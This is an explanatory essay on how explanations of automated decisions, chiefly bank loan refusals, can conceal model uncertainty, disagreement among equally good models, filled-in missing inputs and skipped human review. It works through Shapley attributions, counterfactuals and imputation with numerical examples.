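# Communicating uncertainty and missing evidence in explanations of automated decisions

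## What is in an explanation of an automated decision, and what can be left out?

An automated decision is a decision about a person or organisation that software makes, or that an official makes largely by following the software's output. Banks decide loan applications this way. The Australian government once used such a system to raise debts against welfare recipients, and officials in the United States relied on one when they cancelled humanities grants. The affected person is the person or organisation the decision is about. The explanation is whatever the decision-maker gives as its reasons, and it may be a letter, a list of factors, a chart or a paragraph of generated text.

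An explanation can be true in every word and still mislead readers about how solid the decision was. This can happen when it doesn't mention that the system was unsure, that the system lacked information the decision called for, or that the organisation used the system outside the conditions it had agreed in advance.

### An invented loan refusal

In an invented case, a bank's software scores loan applications, and the pass mark is 60. An applicant scores 55, so the bank refuses the loan. Its letter gives two reasons, both true of the applicant: heavy use of existing credit cards and a modest income.

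The bank leaves three facts out of the letter. Among other models that predict repayment just as well as the bank's, some would approve this applicant's loan and others would refuse it. The bank had no figure for the applicant's years in the current job, which is a required input to its model. The bank's rules also require a file like this to go to a member of staff before any refusal, but this one did not.

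### From the application form to the refusal

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) divide the life of an automated decision system into twelve steps, including procurement, testing and audit. A single application goes through only some of these steps.

The bank first gathers data from the applicant, its own databases and sometimes public records, which staff or software look up. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) lists ways this can go wrong. For example, the applicant may have changed jobs since the last update, or a public record may belong to someone else with the same name. Applicants usually know only the data they entered themselves.

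Many scoring models need a number in every field, so the software then fills each blank with an estimate, often the average for other people (this is called imputation). Cobbe and colleagues count the method of filling blanks among the human choices that go into building a model. So someone at the bank or its supplier decided how to treat a blank job history well before this applicant applied.

The model turns the inputs into a score, and the bank compares the score with its cut-off. Freiesleben and colleagues write these two steps as one rule. The bank approves the loan when

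p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ stands for the applicant's details as the bank holds them, p̂ for the model's estimate of the chance of repayment, and τ for the cut-off. Beside it they set the rule that the bank would follow if it could, p(x) > τ, with the true details and the true chance of repayment for someone with those details. Each accent marks a place where a record or an estimate stands in for the real thing. The blank job history is a difference between x̃ and x. Disagreement among equally good models is a symptom of the distance between p̂ and p. For the skipped human check the formula has no symbol at all: a 55 produces a refusal whether or not the bank's rules allowed anyone to refuse on the formula alone.

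After the cut-off, a member of staff either checks the file or skips the check. Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to record what actually happens at this point, because daily practice tends to differ from the written procedure. Only a log of the particular file will show whether anyone looked at it, since the bank's manual just describes how staff handle such files in general.

### Writing the reasons

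The last step is to write the reasons, which is usually separate from making the decision. A small decision tree needs no separate explanation, because a reader can follow the applicant's details down the branches to the answer. For models too complicated to read in this way, organisations use post-hoc explanations, which describe an output after the model has produced it. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) observe that these explanations often come from other software, which may need only the ability to feed the model chosen inputs and collect the outputs.

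Feature attribution is a common tool that explains an output by giving each input a share of the credit or blame. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes one version for credit refusals. The software starts with the details of an applicant who passed, replaces them with the refused applicant's details one group at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. The size of a change can depend on which groups the software has already replaced, so it averages each group's changes over every possible order. The resulting shares are Shapley values, an idea from game theory.

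Suppose the comparison applicant scored 70 and differs from the refused applicant only in card use and income. Replacing the comparison applicant's card use with the refused applicant's lowers the score by 8 points, to 62, and then replacing income lowers it by 7, to 55. In the other order, replacing income lowers the score by 4 points, to 66, and then replacing card use lowers it by 11, to 55. Averaged over the two orders, card use accounts for 9.5 points and income for 5.5. With six groups of inputs, this takes 64 runs of the model for each comparison applicant. The group that accounts for the most points becomes the leading candidate to be named in the letter.

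The two shares add up to 15 points, exactly the difference between the applicants' scores, which is a large part of why such reasons sound complete. But both scores are outputs of one model, run on whatever numbers were in the two files. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes that an exact sum establishes that the shares account for the chosen comparison, but establishes nothing about the quality of the inputs.

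Language models increasingly draft the text of explanations. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) describe the process in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. After one model makes the prediction, software computes and ranks attributions using SHAP, a popular method also built on Shapley values. A language model then receives the top three attributions, the applicant's details, the predicted probability, the cut-off, some background and instructions on what to write. The sample refusal they print cites a "70% likelihood of credit risk", a requested repayment period of 48 months against an average of around 18 among approved applicants, and a credit history that counted in the applicant's favour. The text is fluent and specific, but a reader could not tell whether any of those details was a filled-in value, and the language model could not have included that information unless somebody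 had marked the value as an estimate.

The other common form is the counterfactual explanation, a statement of the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of a loan that the lender would have approved had the applicant's income been $5,000 higher. Software usually finds such statements by searching for altered inputs that produce a different decision. Several such statements are normally true at once. The refused applicant might have been approved with lower card balances, a higher income, or a little of both, and which of these is the "smallest" change depends on how one weighs changes in income against changes in card balances.

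Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that knowing which inputs influenced a prediction does not tell anyone whether the prediction respected the constraints that were supposed to govern it. This criticism is more convincing than Leonelli's claim that post-hoc explanations have no formal connection to the model they describe. That claim is too strong for the attribution worked through above, where every number comes from running the model.

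*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input, and shows that established measures of it can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose the bank's letter passed every measure, and high card use and modest income really did lower the score. The letter could still leave out the blank job field, the skipped check and the models that disagree, because a faithful explanation only has to describe the model's behaviour. The job field was blank before the model ran, the check was skipped after it had finished, and the models that disagree were never part of the bank's system.

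### Confidence, inputs and limits

Confidence is an estimate of how likely the system's output is to be right in a given case. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a program that identifies birds, which should report when a photograph is too blurred to name the species. If it gives the user only a species name anyway, the user isn't told how uncertain the identification is, which is the first gap.

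The applicant's score of 55 is five points below the cutoff, but it doesn't measure confidence, because nobody can tell whether five points is a lot without knowing how scores relate to repayment. A probability comes closer if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match outcomes. Of 100 applicants to whom such a model gives an 80% chance of repaying, about 80 repay. Even then, the probability describes a group. If 80% of a bank's borrowers repay, the bank could assign 80% to every one of them, and its figures would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling borrowers apart. Overall accuracy has the same weakness. Huang and Grote point out that if a model is right 95% of the time, a person who disputes a decision has to argue that their case is among the 5% it gets wrong.

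The disagreement in the loan example is a case of predictive multiplicity, in which equally good models give different answers for the same person. Freiesleben and colleagues explain that developers make many choices while building a model, some of them arbitrary, such as the random seed used in training. Different choices produce models that perform about equally well overall but disagree about individuals. If there is no reason to prefer the bank's model to the others, a refusal deserves less trust when half of the others would approve the loan than when all of them would refuse it, but the applicant could receive the same letter in either case.

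A missing input is information needed for the decision that the system did not have or did not read. If an agency's software reads only the first page of a medical report, the rest of the report is a missing input, even though the agency has it on file. An approved limit is a condition that an organisation sets in advance on how it may use a system, such as the system's purpose, its cut-off score, the data it requires or the human check that must follow. A bank that approves a model for small personal loans and then uses it for mortgages has breached an approved limit.

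Phillips and colleagues cover two of these problems with one principle, "knowledge limits". They propose that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output. Showing the bird program an apple violates the first condition. Phillips and colleagues don't treat missing inputs separately, perhaps because a missing input often shows up as low confidence. But if the software fills the empty field with an average, the model can still return a score that looks confident, which is a good reason to separate missing inputs from low confidence.

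### Who reads the explanation

A person who has been refused can seek recourse or contest the decision. Recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a different decision next time, for instance by paying down credit card debt and applying again. Contesting means arguing that the decision was wrong, for instance by showing the bank a long and steady job history that it didn't have on file. Huang and Grote describe recourse as looking forward and contesting as looking back, but usage varies, and Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, treat recourse as one form of contestability. Even so, someone seeking recourse accepts the decision and wants to know what to change, whereas someone contesting it suspects an error and wants to know where to look for it.

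The bank's letter serves the first purpose fairly well but is almost useless for the second, because each of the applicant's best arguments rests on a fact that the bank left out. Huang and Grote point out that a statement of the model's uncertainty doesn't explain why the application was refused, but may still help the applicant argue for overturning the refusal. Yurrita and colleagues note that, besides the output, people may object to the system's goals, its data sources or automation itself.

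A reviewer is a person, such as an official, caseworker or judge, who checks the decision before or after it takes effect. The loan officer who should have seen the file would have needed to know which values were estimates, how much to trust the score and why the rules required a check. A list of the two largest factors would mostly have encouraged the officer to agree.

Courts also ask whether the decision was acceptable by some standard. Yurrita and colleagues distinguish explanations, which are factual accounts of how a decision came about, from justifications, which measure it against a norm. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between descriptive and normative explainability. A court also needs to know that the reasons it is given are the ones the organisation acted on. Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that organisations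 usually keep the inputs and the outcome of a decision, but less often record which rule somebody applied to get from one to the other, on whose authority and within what limits. An account of that step written later may be accurate, but a reader of the record cannot tell it from a rationalisation.

Auditors care less about one applicant than about patterns across many cases. For example, it would be a finding if a thousand blank job fields were all filled with the same average and all followed by refusals. To detect such a pattern, auditors need data on every file, including those nobody complained about.

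An explanation need not give everyone all the information. An applicant, for example, would be no better off with the auditor's data. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information, or information in the wrong form, can hide a process as effectively as secrecy does.

### Why a gap stays hidden

Sometimes somebody knows about a problem and deliberately keeps it out of the explanation. Huang and Grote point out that an organisation that helps people find its errors risks losing their trust and may face liability claims. It can avoid this without lying, because many counterfactuals are true of the same refusal and it can choose the ones that suit it. They call this "explanation hacking", a term they borrow.

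Information is probably left out more often through neglect than on purpose. Cobbe and colleagues add "unwitting opacity" to the usual list of reasons why automated decision systems are hard to understand, meaning that the people who build and run them do not think to record the relevant facts. For example, if a programmer fills blank values with averages and doesn't flag them, nobody who uses the data later, including the bank's own staff, can tell which values were missing.

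Other gaps come from the limits of the method, so even a careful and honest bank cannot close them by writing a better letter. An attribution computed from one model cannot show that other models disagree, even if it is computed correctly. More generally, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that explanations of single outputs are too weak a tool for analysing arbitrarily complex models, and conjectures that they can be useful for every case only if the model is already simple.

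The cause of an omission matters because the remedies differ. Penalties or outside inspection might deter concealment, while a flag on filled-in values is easy to add and addresses much of the neglect. If the method is at fault, the bank has to compute something extra, such as the answers of several models, before it has anything to disclose. In the loan example, the disagreement among models went unreported because of the method's limits, while the blank job field looks like a case of neglect. The skipped check could reflect neglect or intent, and the applicant, who has only the letter, cannot tell which.

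## How can an explanation hide that the system was unsure?

A bank can be unsure about an applicant for two different reasons. The first is that a person with good pay and low card balances may lose their job next year and default, which nothing on the application form would have predicted. Even a perfect model could give such a person only a probability of repaying. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, though "outcome uncertainty" is plainer.

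The bank may also not know which of several equally good models is right. This is epistemic uncertainty, or model uncertainty. Records of more borrowers would usually reduce it, but only new kinds of information about the applicant could reduce outcome uncertainty.

### How a cut-off and a list of factors remove the doubt

Three invented applicants to the same bank, where the pass mark is 60, might look like this:

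| Applicant | Bank's score | Scores from other equally good models | Decision | Reasons in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15 to 25 | Refused | Heavy card use, modest income |
| B | 58 | 56 to 63 | Refused | Heavy card use, modest income |
| C | 50 | 30 to 80 | Refused | Heavy card use, modest income |

A is a clear case and B is a near tie, while the models give the bank very little basis for judging C. Applying the cut-off keeps only whether each score was above or below it.

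The list of factors doesn't restore the lost information. If each applicant is compared with one who scored 70, card use might account for 30 points of the difference and income for 20 in A's case, 7 and 5 in B's, and 12 and 8 in C's. The factors rank in the same order each time, so the letters are identical. Printing the points would distinguish A from B, but it would not reveal the doubt about C, which comes from the scores other models would have given.

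Freiesleben and colleagues link near ties like B's to outcome uncertainty and wide spreads like C's to model uncertainty. The first link holds when the cut-off is close to a 50% chance of repayment, but a bank that lends only above 90% can have a near tie over an applicant who will very probably repay.

A calibrated probability in the letter would show the applicant outcome uncertainty, but could still hide model uncertainty. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, point out that calibrated models can give conflicting predictions. For example, one model might group borrowers by income and another by years in the job. If 70% of borrowers in the applicant's income group repay, but only 50% of those with similar years in the job do, each figure is accurate for its group. With a cut-off of 60%, the first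 model would approve the loan and the second would refuse it.

### Why equally good models disagree

If a model makes mistakes, another model can make just as many about different people. For example, if two models are each wrong about 10 of the same 100 borrowers, and never about the same borrower, they are equally accurate but disagree about 20 people.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, work out how bad this can get with more models. If r out of K models are wrong about someone, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Disagreement is greatest when the mistakes fall as evenly as possible across people. Write μ for the average number of models that are wrong about a person. When μ is a whole number, the chance that two randomly chosen models agree about a randomly chosen person is at least

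1 − 2μ(K − μ) / (K(K − 1))

If 20 models are each wrong 30% of the time, an average of 6 are wrong on each case (μ = 6), and the minimum agreement is about 56%. Equal accuracy therefore guarantees little agreement, although real models often agree far more than the minimum.

A set of equally good models is called a Rashomon set, after the 1950 Kurosawa film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. Researchers differ on which models belong in it. Singh and Castillo include any model of the chosen type whose performance is within a fixed margin of the best, as do Frohnapfel and colleagues. Freiesleben and colleagues instead include the models that the same development process could have produced from the same data, because such models also reflect what the developers know about the subject.

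### A minimum chance of error

Suppose the bank in the loan example retrains its model 20 times, changing only choices it had no strong reason to make one way or the other. Eleven of the new models refuse the loan and nine approve it.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that these shares set a minimum for the chance of error, something that counterfactuals and similar explanations cannot provide. By a correct decision they mean the one the bank would make if it knew the true probability of repayment for someone with this applicant's details. That decision is either to refuse or to approve. If the bank should refuse, the nine approving models are wrong, which is 45% of them. If it should approve, the eleven refusing models are wrong, which is 55%. Nobody knows which is the case, but at least 45% of the models are wrong either way. In general,

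P(wrong decision) ≥ min{P(approve), P(refuse)}

where the probabilities are taken over all the models that the process might have produced. The estimate for the loan is the smaller of 9/20 and 11/20, or 0.45. The highest possible value is 0.5.

This number is a minimum error rate for the bank's way of building models, applied to this applicant, before anyone knows which model the bank will end up with. It is not quite the chance that this particular refusal was wrong. Nor is it the applicant's chance of repaying, since a correct decision in this sense can still turn out badly.

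The difference matters most when the bank's model is the only one that disagrees. If 19 of the 20 models had approved the loan, the estimate would be 0.05, the same as if 19 had refused it. Yet a refused applicant has an excellent argument against the decision in the first case and almost none in the second. The "conflict ratio" that Frohnapfel and colleagues propose is the same formula and has the same weakness. The full count, 11 to 9, serves applicants better than the smaller share alone.

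Twenty models is also a small sample. By a standard calculation, the 95% interval for the share of all such models that would approve the loan runs from about 26% to 66%. Freiesleben and colleagues show that the estimate tends to be too low, because it always uses whichever share happens to be smaller in the sample. If all such models were split evenly, samples of 20 would give an average estimate of about 0.41 instead of 0.5.

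### Testing the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the applicant's details are correct, but in the loan example they may not be, because the bank had no job history and its software filled in an estimate. The inequality still holds, because at least 9 of the 20 models are wrong whichever decision is right given the true details. But a bad input can make the minimum too low to be useful. If the filled-in value led all 20 models to refuse the loan, the minimum would be zero even though all 20 might be wrong. A flaw in the training data shared by all the models could have the same effect.

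The more important assumption is that the bank has no good reason to prefer its own model. The proof treats that model as a random draw from the possible ones. If the bank could show that its model had been more accurate than the others for past applicants like this one, the nine approvals would count for less. This is possible even if the models are equally accurate overall, since their accuracy can still differ for a particular group.

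However, the reason has to concern accuracy. A bank may sensibly choose a model because its staff can understand it, or because its errors fall more evenly across groups, but neither reason is evidence that the model is right about this applicant. The bank could also let all the models vote, which would give a more stable answer. But a vote of 11 to 9 is still a near tie, and the applicant would still see only "refused".

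### How often models disagree in practice

Frohnapfel and colleagues trained decision trees to predict which US defendants would reoffend within two years, using data on people scored by the risk tool COMPAS. With 500 trees, about 48% of people received at least one conflicting prediction. A program that finds every sufficiently good tree of a simple kind produced over 2 million trees, but the share of people with conflicting predictions rose only to 52%. A bank could therefore find most of the disagreement without an enormous number of models.

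How the bank retrains probably matters more. Frohnapfel and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in which half of the cases were coin flips by design. They trained 10,000 models on one fixed sample, varying only the settings and random seeds, and these models missed much of the disagreement. Another 200 models, each trained on a random resample of the same data, came much closer to the true amount. A bank that changed only the random seed would probably report too little disagreement.

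Singh and Castillo found less disagreement in a study of RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They built 78 similarly good alternative models and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two randomly chosen models agreed about a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people, so two models disagreed about 30% of the time on the remaining 30% or so. Most of the disagreement was close to the cut-off, even though the models gave the inputs very different weights.

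The two studies are hard to compare. Frohnapfel and colleagues counted trees within 5 percentage points of the best on a measure that combines accuracy and simplicity. Singh and Castillo used a margin of 1 point, and also required comparable error rates across groups and risk scores that never rise as a prisoner makes progress. They suggest these extra conditions may be one reason their models agreed so often.

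*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that, on several medical tasks, models with statistically indistinguishable performance gave different predictions for individual patients. Predictions differed less among models with more capacity because those models were more accurate. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, so there are fewer cases where their predictions can differ.

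Developers can also try to reconcile models directly. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a method by Roth and colleagues that finds the regions where two models differ substantially and moves their predictions closer together. This can reduce model uncertainty, but the decision is still a near tie for an applicant whose true probability is right at the cut-off.

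### When the list of factors is unstable

The list of factors is itself an estimate. In the loan example, the attribution compared the refused applicant with someone who scored 70, and gave card use 9.5 points and income 5.5. Suppose the software had also drawn a second comparison applicant, who scored 68, owed almost as much on cards and earned far more. Compared with that person, card use might account for 3 points and income for 10. Averaged over both comparisons, income would then account for 7.75 points and card use for 6.25, so the two reasons in the letter would swap places even though the model and the refused applicant had not changed.

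SHAP, the attribution method behind many such lists, usually compares a person with a random sample of other people. An exact calculation must also consider every combination of the other inputs. Each added input doubles the number of combinations, so general-purpose versions of SHAP often sample those too. One of these, KernelSHAP, matches the exact values only with infinitely many samples, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). TreeSHAP, a version for tree-based models, keeps the properties of the exact calculation.

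LIME, another popular method, has a similar problem. It generates random variations on the applicant's details, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear formula to the results. A new set of variations gives a somewhat different formula.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much the lists change. They kept the model and the person fixed, ran SHAP five times with a fresh sample of 100 comparison people each time, and compared every pair of runs. In one confident refusal from German Credit, a dataset of about 1,000 loan applicants, one run gave the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three factors, while another gave savings, checking account status and credit history.

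That example is extreme. On German Credit and a small diabetes dataset, the factor that ranked highest on average came first in about 96% to 97% of runs. On Give Me Some Credit, which has 45,000 records, it came first in only 70% of runs, and the top factor differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. A better sampling method reduced this disagreement to 32.0%. These figures all come from one type of neural network, so a bank with a simpler model might see less instability.

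Hwang and colleagues found that the points changed very little overall between runs, but the rankings changed a lot. When several factors have nearly equal shares of the points, a tiny change can reorder them. This is a problem for refusal letters, which usually give the ranking without the points.

An unstable list is also an unreliable sign that the decision was doubtful. Explanations of uncertain predictions were generally less stable than those of confident ones, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset the reverse was sometimes true. Replacing the random sample with a fixed summary of typical people made the results much more repeatable, but often produced a different top three from a calculation that used all the training data. For decision trees on Give Me Some Credit, the difference exceeded the researchers' benchmark in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random sampling. A bank could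 also rerun the software until it got a list it preferred.

### What attributions cannot tell an applicant

Different explanation methods can also disagree about the same decision, which Krishna and colleagues named the "disagreement problem". One reason is that the methods measure different things. LIME describes how the model behaves for inputs close to the applicant's, while SHAP compares the applicant with other people who may be very different.

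A model's score might rise from 40 at an income of $20,000 to 70 at $60,000, then fall to 65 at $80,000 and keep falling. When an applicant who earns $80,000 is compared with one who earns $20,000, SHAP attributes 25 points to income. A slightly higher income would lower this applicant's score, but a reader of the explanation would naturally conclude that earning more helps.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

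- **Completeness:** the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output for the comparison group.
- **Linearity:** if the model just adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the share it would get on its own.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks. Suppose someone looks at an input's share and tries to tell whether a small increase in that input would raise or lower the score. Whatever rule they use,

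sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Here sensitivity is how often the rule correctly answers "lower", and specificity is how often it correctly answers "raise". Each is measured for the model on which the rule scores lowest on that measure. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss.

The proof shows how to construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the applicant and any chosen share, by changing how the model behaves further away. This requires a comparison group that includes people unlike the applicant, and a type of model flexible enough to behave differently near the applicant and further away, such as a neural network. The theorem does not apply to linear models, because most attribution methods describe them correctly.

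A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and tested the attributions on 20 examples per dataset. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and some other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images they too performed about as well as guessing. The test was small, but its results agree with the theory.

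The 9.5 and 5.5 points in the loan example are still correct, but the theorem undermines the inference from "modest income was a reason" to "a higher income would help", which many refused applicants will make. A bank can avoid this problem by building a model in which more income never lowers the score. It could then state the direction of income's effect without any attribution.

Otherwise, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the inputs and running the model again. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would usually be enough to detect whether small changes to ten inputs affect the output, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. Their formula for a single input gives five runs a 92% chance of detecting an effect of the same size. Answering one question about income this way takes less computation than producing a SHAP explanation.

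*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are collinear (they rise and fall together, as card balances and total debt often do). In a simulation with two such inputs of equal effect, their order flipped nearly half the time, and a different version of SHAP did no better. If the effects are unequal, a version of SHAP that accounts for the correlation can sometimes distinguish the two inputs.

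### Putting intervals around the factors

One response is to report how uncertain each share is. Hwang and colleagues cite a Bayesian method by Slack and colleagues that gives each attribution a credible interval, a range likely to contain its true value. If card use accounted for 9.5 points and income for 5.5, each give or take 3, the ranges would overlap, and a reader would know not to rely on the order of the two factors.

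Hwang and colleagues argue that a measure of spread alone doesn't show whether the variation is large enough to matter. They recommend running the explanation several times and reporting how the rankings vary. A bank could then tell the applicant that card use ranked first in three runs out of five. In one of their tests, explaining 9,000 predictions took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each. At that rate, five runs for one refused applicant would take less than a minute.

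Such intervals cover only the noise in the explanation of one model. With enough samples, they would shrink to almost nothing even though the 20 retrained models would still split 11 to 9.

### Should the bank report the disagreement?

If a bank told applicants how its models disagreed, everyone near the cut-off might demand a second opinion from another model, and appeals could go on indefinitely. To settle such appeals in advance for prisoners, Singh and Castillo propose a "built-in appeal" that gives each person the lowest risk score from any of the models. Compared with their basic scoring model, this policy reduced false alarms from 43% to 28% of the people who did not reoffend, but increased missed cases from 17% to 31% of those who did.

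Singh and Castillo defend this trade-off on the principle that doubt should favour a person who faces punishment. That argument is weaker for loans. Adding models can also make the rule more generous but never stricter, so a bank that adopted it would in effect lower its cut-off by an amount that depended on the number of models it had trained.

Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend involving a person when the models conflict strongly, which would suit lending better. The bank could set a limit in advance, say 30%, and send a refusal to a member of staff whenever more than that share of the models would approve the loan. The loan, at 45%, would go to staff, while an applicant whom only 5% of the models would approve could not appeal on this ground. Because the limit applies to the share that would approve, and not to whichever share is smaller, staff would also see cases in which the bank's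 model refused a loan that almost all the others would approve.

Freiesleben and colleagues accept that training several models is a burden, especially because each must meet the same fairness standards. But they argue that it may be questionable whether an organisation should automate a decision at all if it cannot give people what they need to contest it.

The objection that the result depends on which models the bank counts is harder to answer. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that their conflict ratio is relative to the type of model, and that a ratio of zero may only mean that the search was too narrow. The result also depends on how far below the best model's accuracy a model can fall and still count as comparable. In one of their experiments, the best model was about 78% accurate, and any model above about 68% counted. If the bank discarded the less accurate half of its 20 models,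 and nine of the remaining ten refused the loan, its estimate would fall from 0.45 to 0.10.

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend drawing the models at random from the plausible, high-performing ones, without looking at the applicant's details. This would stop either side from picking models to suit its case, but somebody still has to decide what counts as high-performing, so the bank should state the performance margin it used alongside the result. The objection is a good reason not to treat 0.45 as a precise probability, but it doesn't justify withholding the figure, because the bank faced the same arbitrary choice among models when it picked the one that refused the loan.

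## What happens to information the system never had?

All 20 retrained models in the loan example used the same estimate of the applicant's years in the current job, so comparing their outputs cannot reveal that the real figure was missing.

### What software does with a blank

The simplest way to fill a blank field is with an average, for everyone or for people in a similar group. A more elaborate method predicts the missing value from the inputs the bank does have. One popular version is MICE (multiple imputation by chained equations), which builds a separate prediction model for each incomplete input.

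Developers can also treat "missing" as a category with its own effect on the score. XGBoost, a widely used tree-based model, does something similar. Wherever it splits applicants by years in the job, for example, it sends those with no value recorded down whichever branch led to smaller errors in training.

Software can also refuse to produce a score until somebody supplies the missing figure. For a loan, this might take a phone call and a few days, and US credit law has a special notice for incomplete applications. At the other extreme, when software cuts off a long document before a language model reads it, there may be no sign that anything is missing.

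Ahmad, Eckert and Teredesai (2019), in *The Challenge of Imputation in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Models*, compared several of these methods on the records of about 76,000 patients in the American Midwest. Their models predicted how many days a patient would stay in hospital. A model that used only complete inputs was wrong by 4.09 days on average. Filling blanks with averages cut the error to 2.40 days, and MICE cut it to 2.08.

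Another model used only whether a result existed for inputs such as laboratory tests, not the result itself, yet its error was only 2.46 days. Doctors order a test when they suspect something, so the existence of a result is informative. A model can therefore do well without filled-in values, at least on this one dataset. But discarding incomplete inputs altogether nearly doubled the error compared with MICE, which helps explain why organisations fill in blanks so often.

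How far an estimate can be trusted depends on why the value is missing. A scanning fault might delete job histories at random. Self-employed applicants might leave the field blank more often, which the bank can allow for if it knows who is self-employed. The hardest case is when the value itself affects whether people fill in the field, for example when those who have just started a job prefer not to mention it. The average of the recorded values would then be too high for most of the people who left the field blank, and a better prediction model wouldn't necessarily help. Ahmad and colleagues mention MICE as a common choice for such data, but standard MICE assumes that the recorded inputs account for the pattern of blanks.

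### Why a filled-in average drops out of the reasons

Suppose the bank's model is a simple formula:

score = 50 + 0.5 × income − 0.3 × card use + 2 × years in job

Income is measured in hundreds of dollars a month, and card use as a percentage of the applicant's credit limit. The applicant has an income of 30 and card use of 60. With the blank field set to the average of 4 years, the score is 50 + 15 − 18 + 8 = 55, and the bank refuses the loan.

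The average applicant has an income of 32, card use of 35 and 4 years in the job, and scores 63.5. A feature attribution has to divide up the difference of 8.5 points between this score and the refused applicant's. In a linear model with independent inputs, each input's share is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average:

- **Card use:** −0.3 × (60 − 35) = −7.5
- **Income:** 0.5 × (30 − 32) = −1
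- **Years in job:** 2 × (4 − 4) = 0

(These differ from the 9.5 and 5.5 points in the earlier example, which compared the applicant with one person who scored 70 and used a model whose inputs interacted.)

The bank's letter therefore gives card use and income as its reasons and does not mention time in the job. But the applicant had actually been in the job for 7 years. With the correct figure, the score would have been 50 + 15 − 18 + 14 = 61, and the bank would have approved the loan.

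To see why, recall that the software replaces the comparison values with the applicant's values one at a time. When it reaches years in the job, it replaces the average, 4, with the applicant's recorded figure, which is also 4. The score doesn't move, whichever other inputs the software has already replaced. In general, input i gets the share

wᵢ × (xᵢ − μᵢ)

where wᵢ is its weight, xᵢ the recorded value and μᵢ the average. If the software has set xᵢ equal to μᵢ, the share is zero however large the weight is.

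The zero is correct in the sense that the blank field gave the model no information about this applicant. But someone who reads "years in job: 0" in a full list of factors will probably conclude that the applicant's job history was unremarkable. If the letter gives only the top two reasons, job history doesn't appear.

### When the share is not zero

The result depends on the bank using the same average both to fill the blank and to make the comparison. If the bank instead compares refused applicants with approved ones, who might average 6 years in the job, the share becomes 2 × (4 − 6) = −4. The letter could then give "short time in current job" as a reason for refusing somebody who has held theirs for seven years.

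Other ways of filling the blank have a similar effect, even when the comparison is with the average applicant:

| Value in the blank field | Years | Score | Share for years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4 | 55 | 0 |
| Median, if it is 3 | 3 | 53 | −2 |
| Prediction from income and card use, if it is 3.2 | 3.2 | 53.4 | −1.6 |
| True figure | 7 | 61 | +6 |

In both middle rows, years in the job would replace income as the second reason. A predicted value is often more accurate than an average, but it can turn an unnoticed gap into a false statement about the applicant.

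A filled-in average can also have a nonzero contribution if the model isn't linear. Suppose each year in the job earns 2 points, up to 5 years. If half of all applicants have 1 year and half have 7, the average is still 4 years. The filled-in 4 earns 8 points, but applicants earn 6 on average, because half earn 2 and half earn 10. The refused applicant would seem to gain 2 points from a job history the bank has never seen.

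Correlation between inputs affects only some versions of SHAP. If the software swaps values one at a time, the result for a linear model holds even when income and years in the job rise together. A version that accounts for the correlation would compare the filled-in value with the value expected from the applicant's income, so it could give the filled-in value a share of the points.

A model with a separate "missing" category can make the gap visible. If a blank gave the applicant fewer points than average, the attribution could list "job history missing", and the applicant would know what to send. This isn't necessarily fairer, since the model would treat them like everyone else who left the field blank.

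A counterfactual explanation could help too. In the linear example, the bank would have approved the loan for anyone with the same income and card use and at least 6.5 years in the job. An applicant who had been in the job for seven years would see at once that something was wrong. However, developers often restrict counterfactuals to things people can change, and applicants can't quickly add several years to their job history.

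### When an estimate is listed as a fact

Ahmad and colleagues print an explanation for one hospital patient in which LIME ranked albumin, a blood test result, as the third most important factor and gave its value as 2.4. The patient had no albumin result on file, so the software had filled in the number. The blood pressure value, ranked fifth, was also an estimate.

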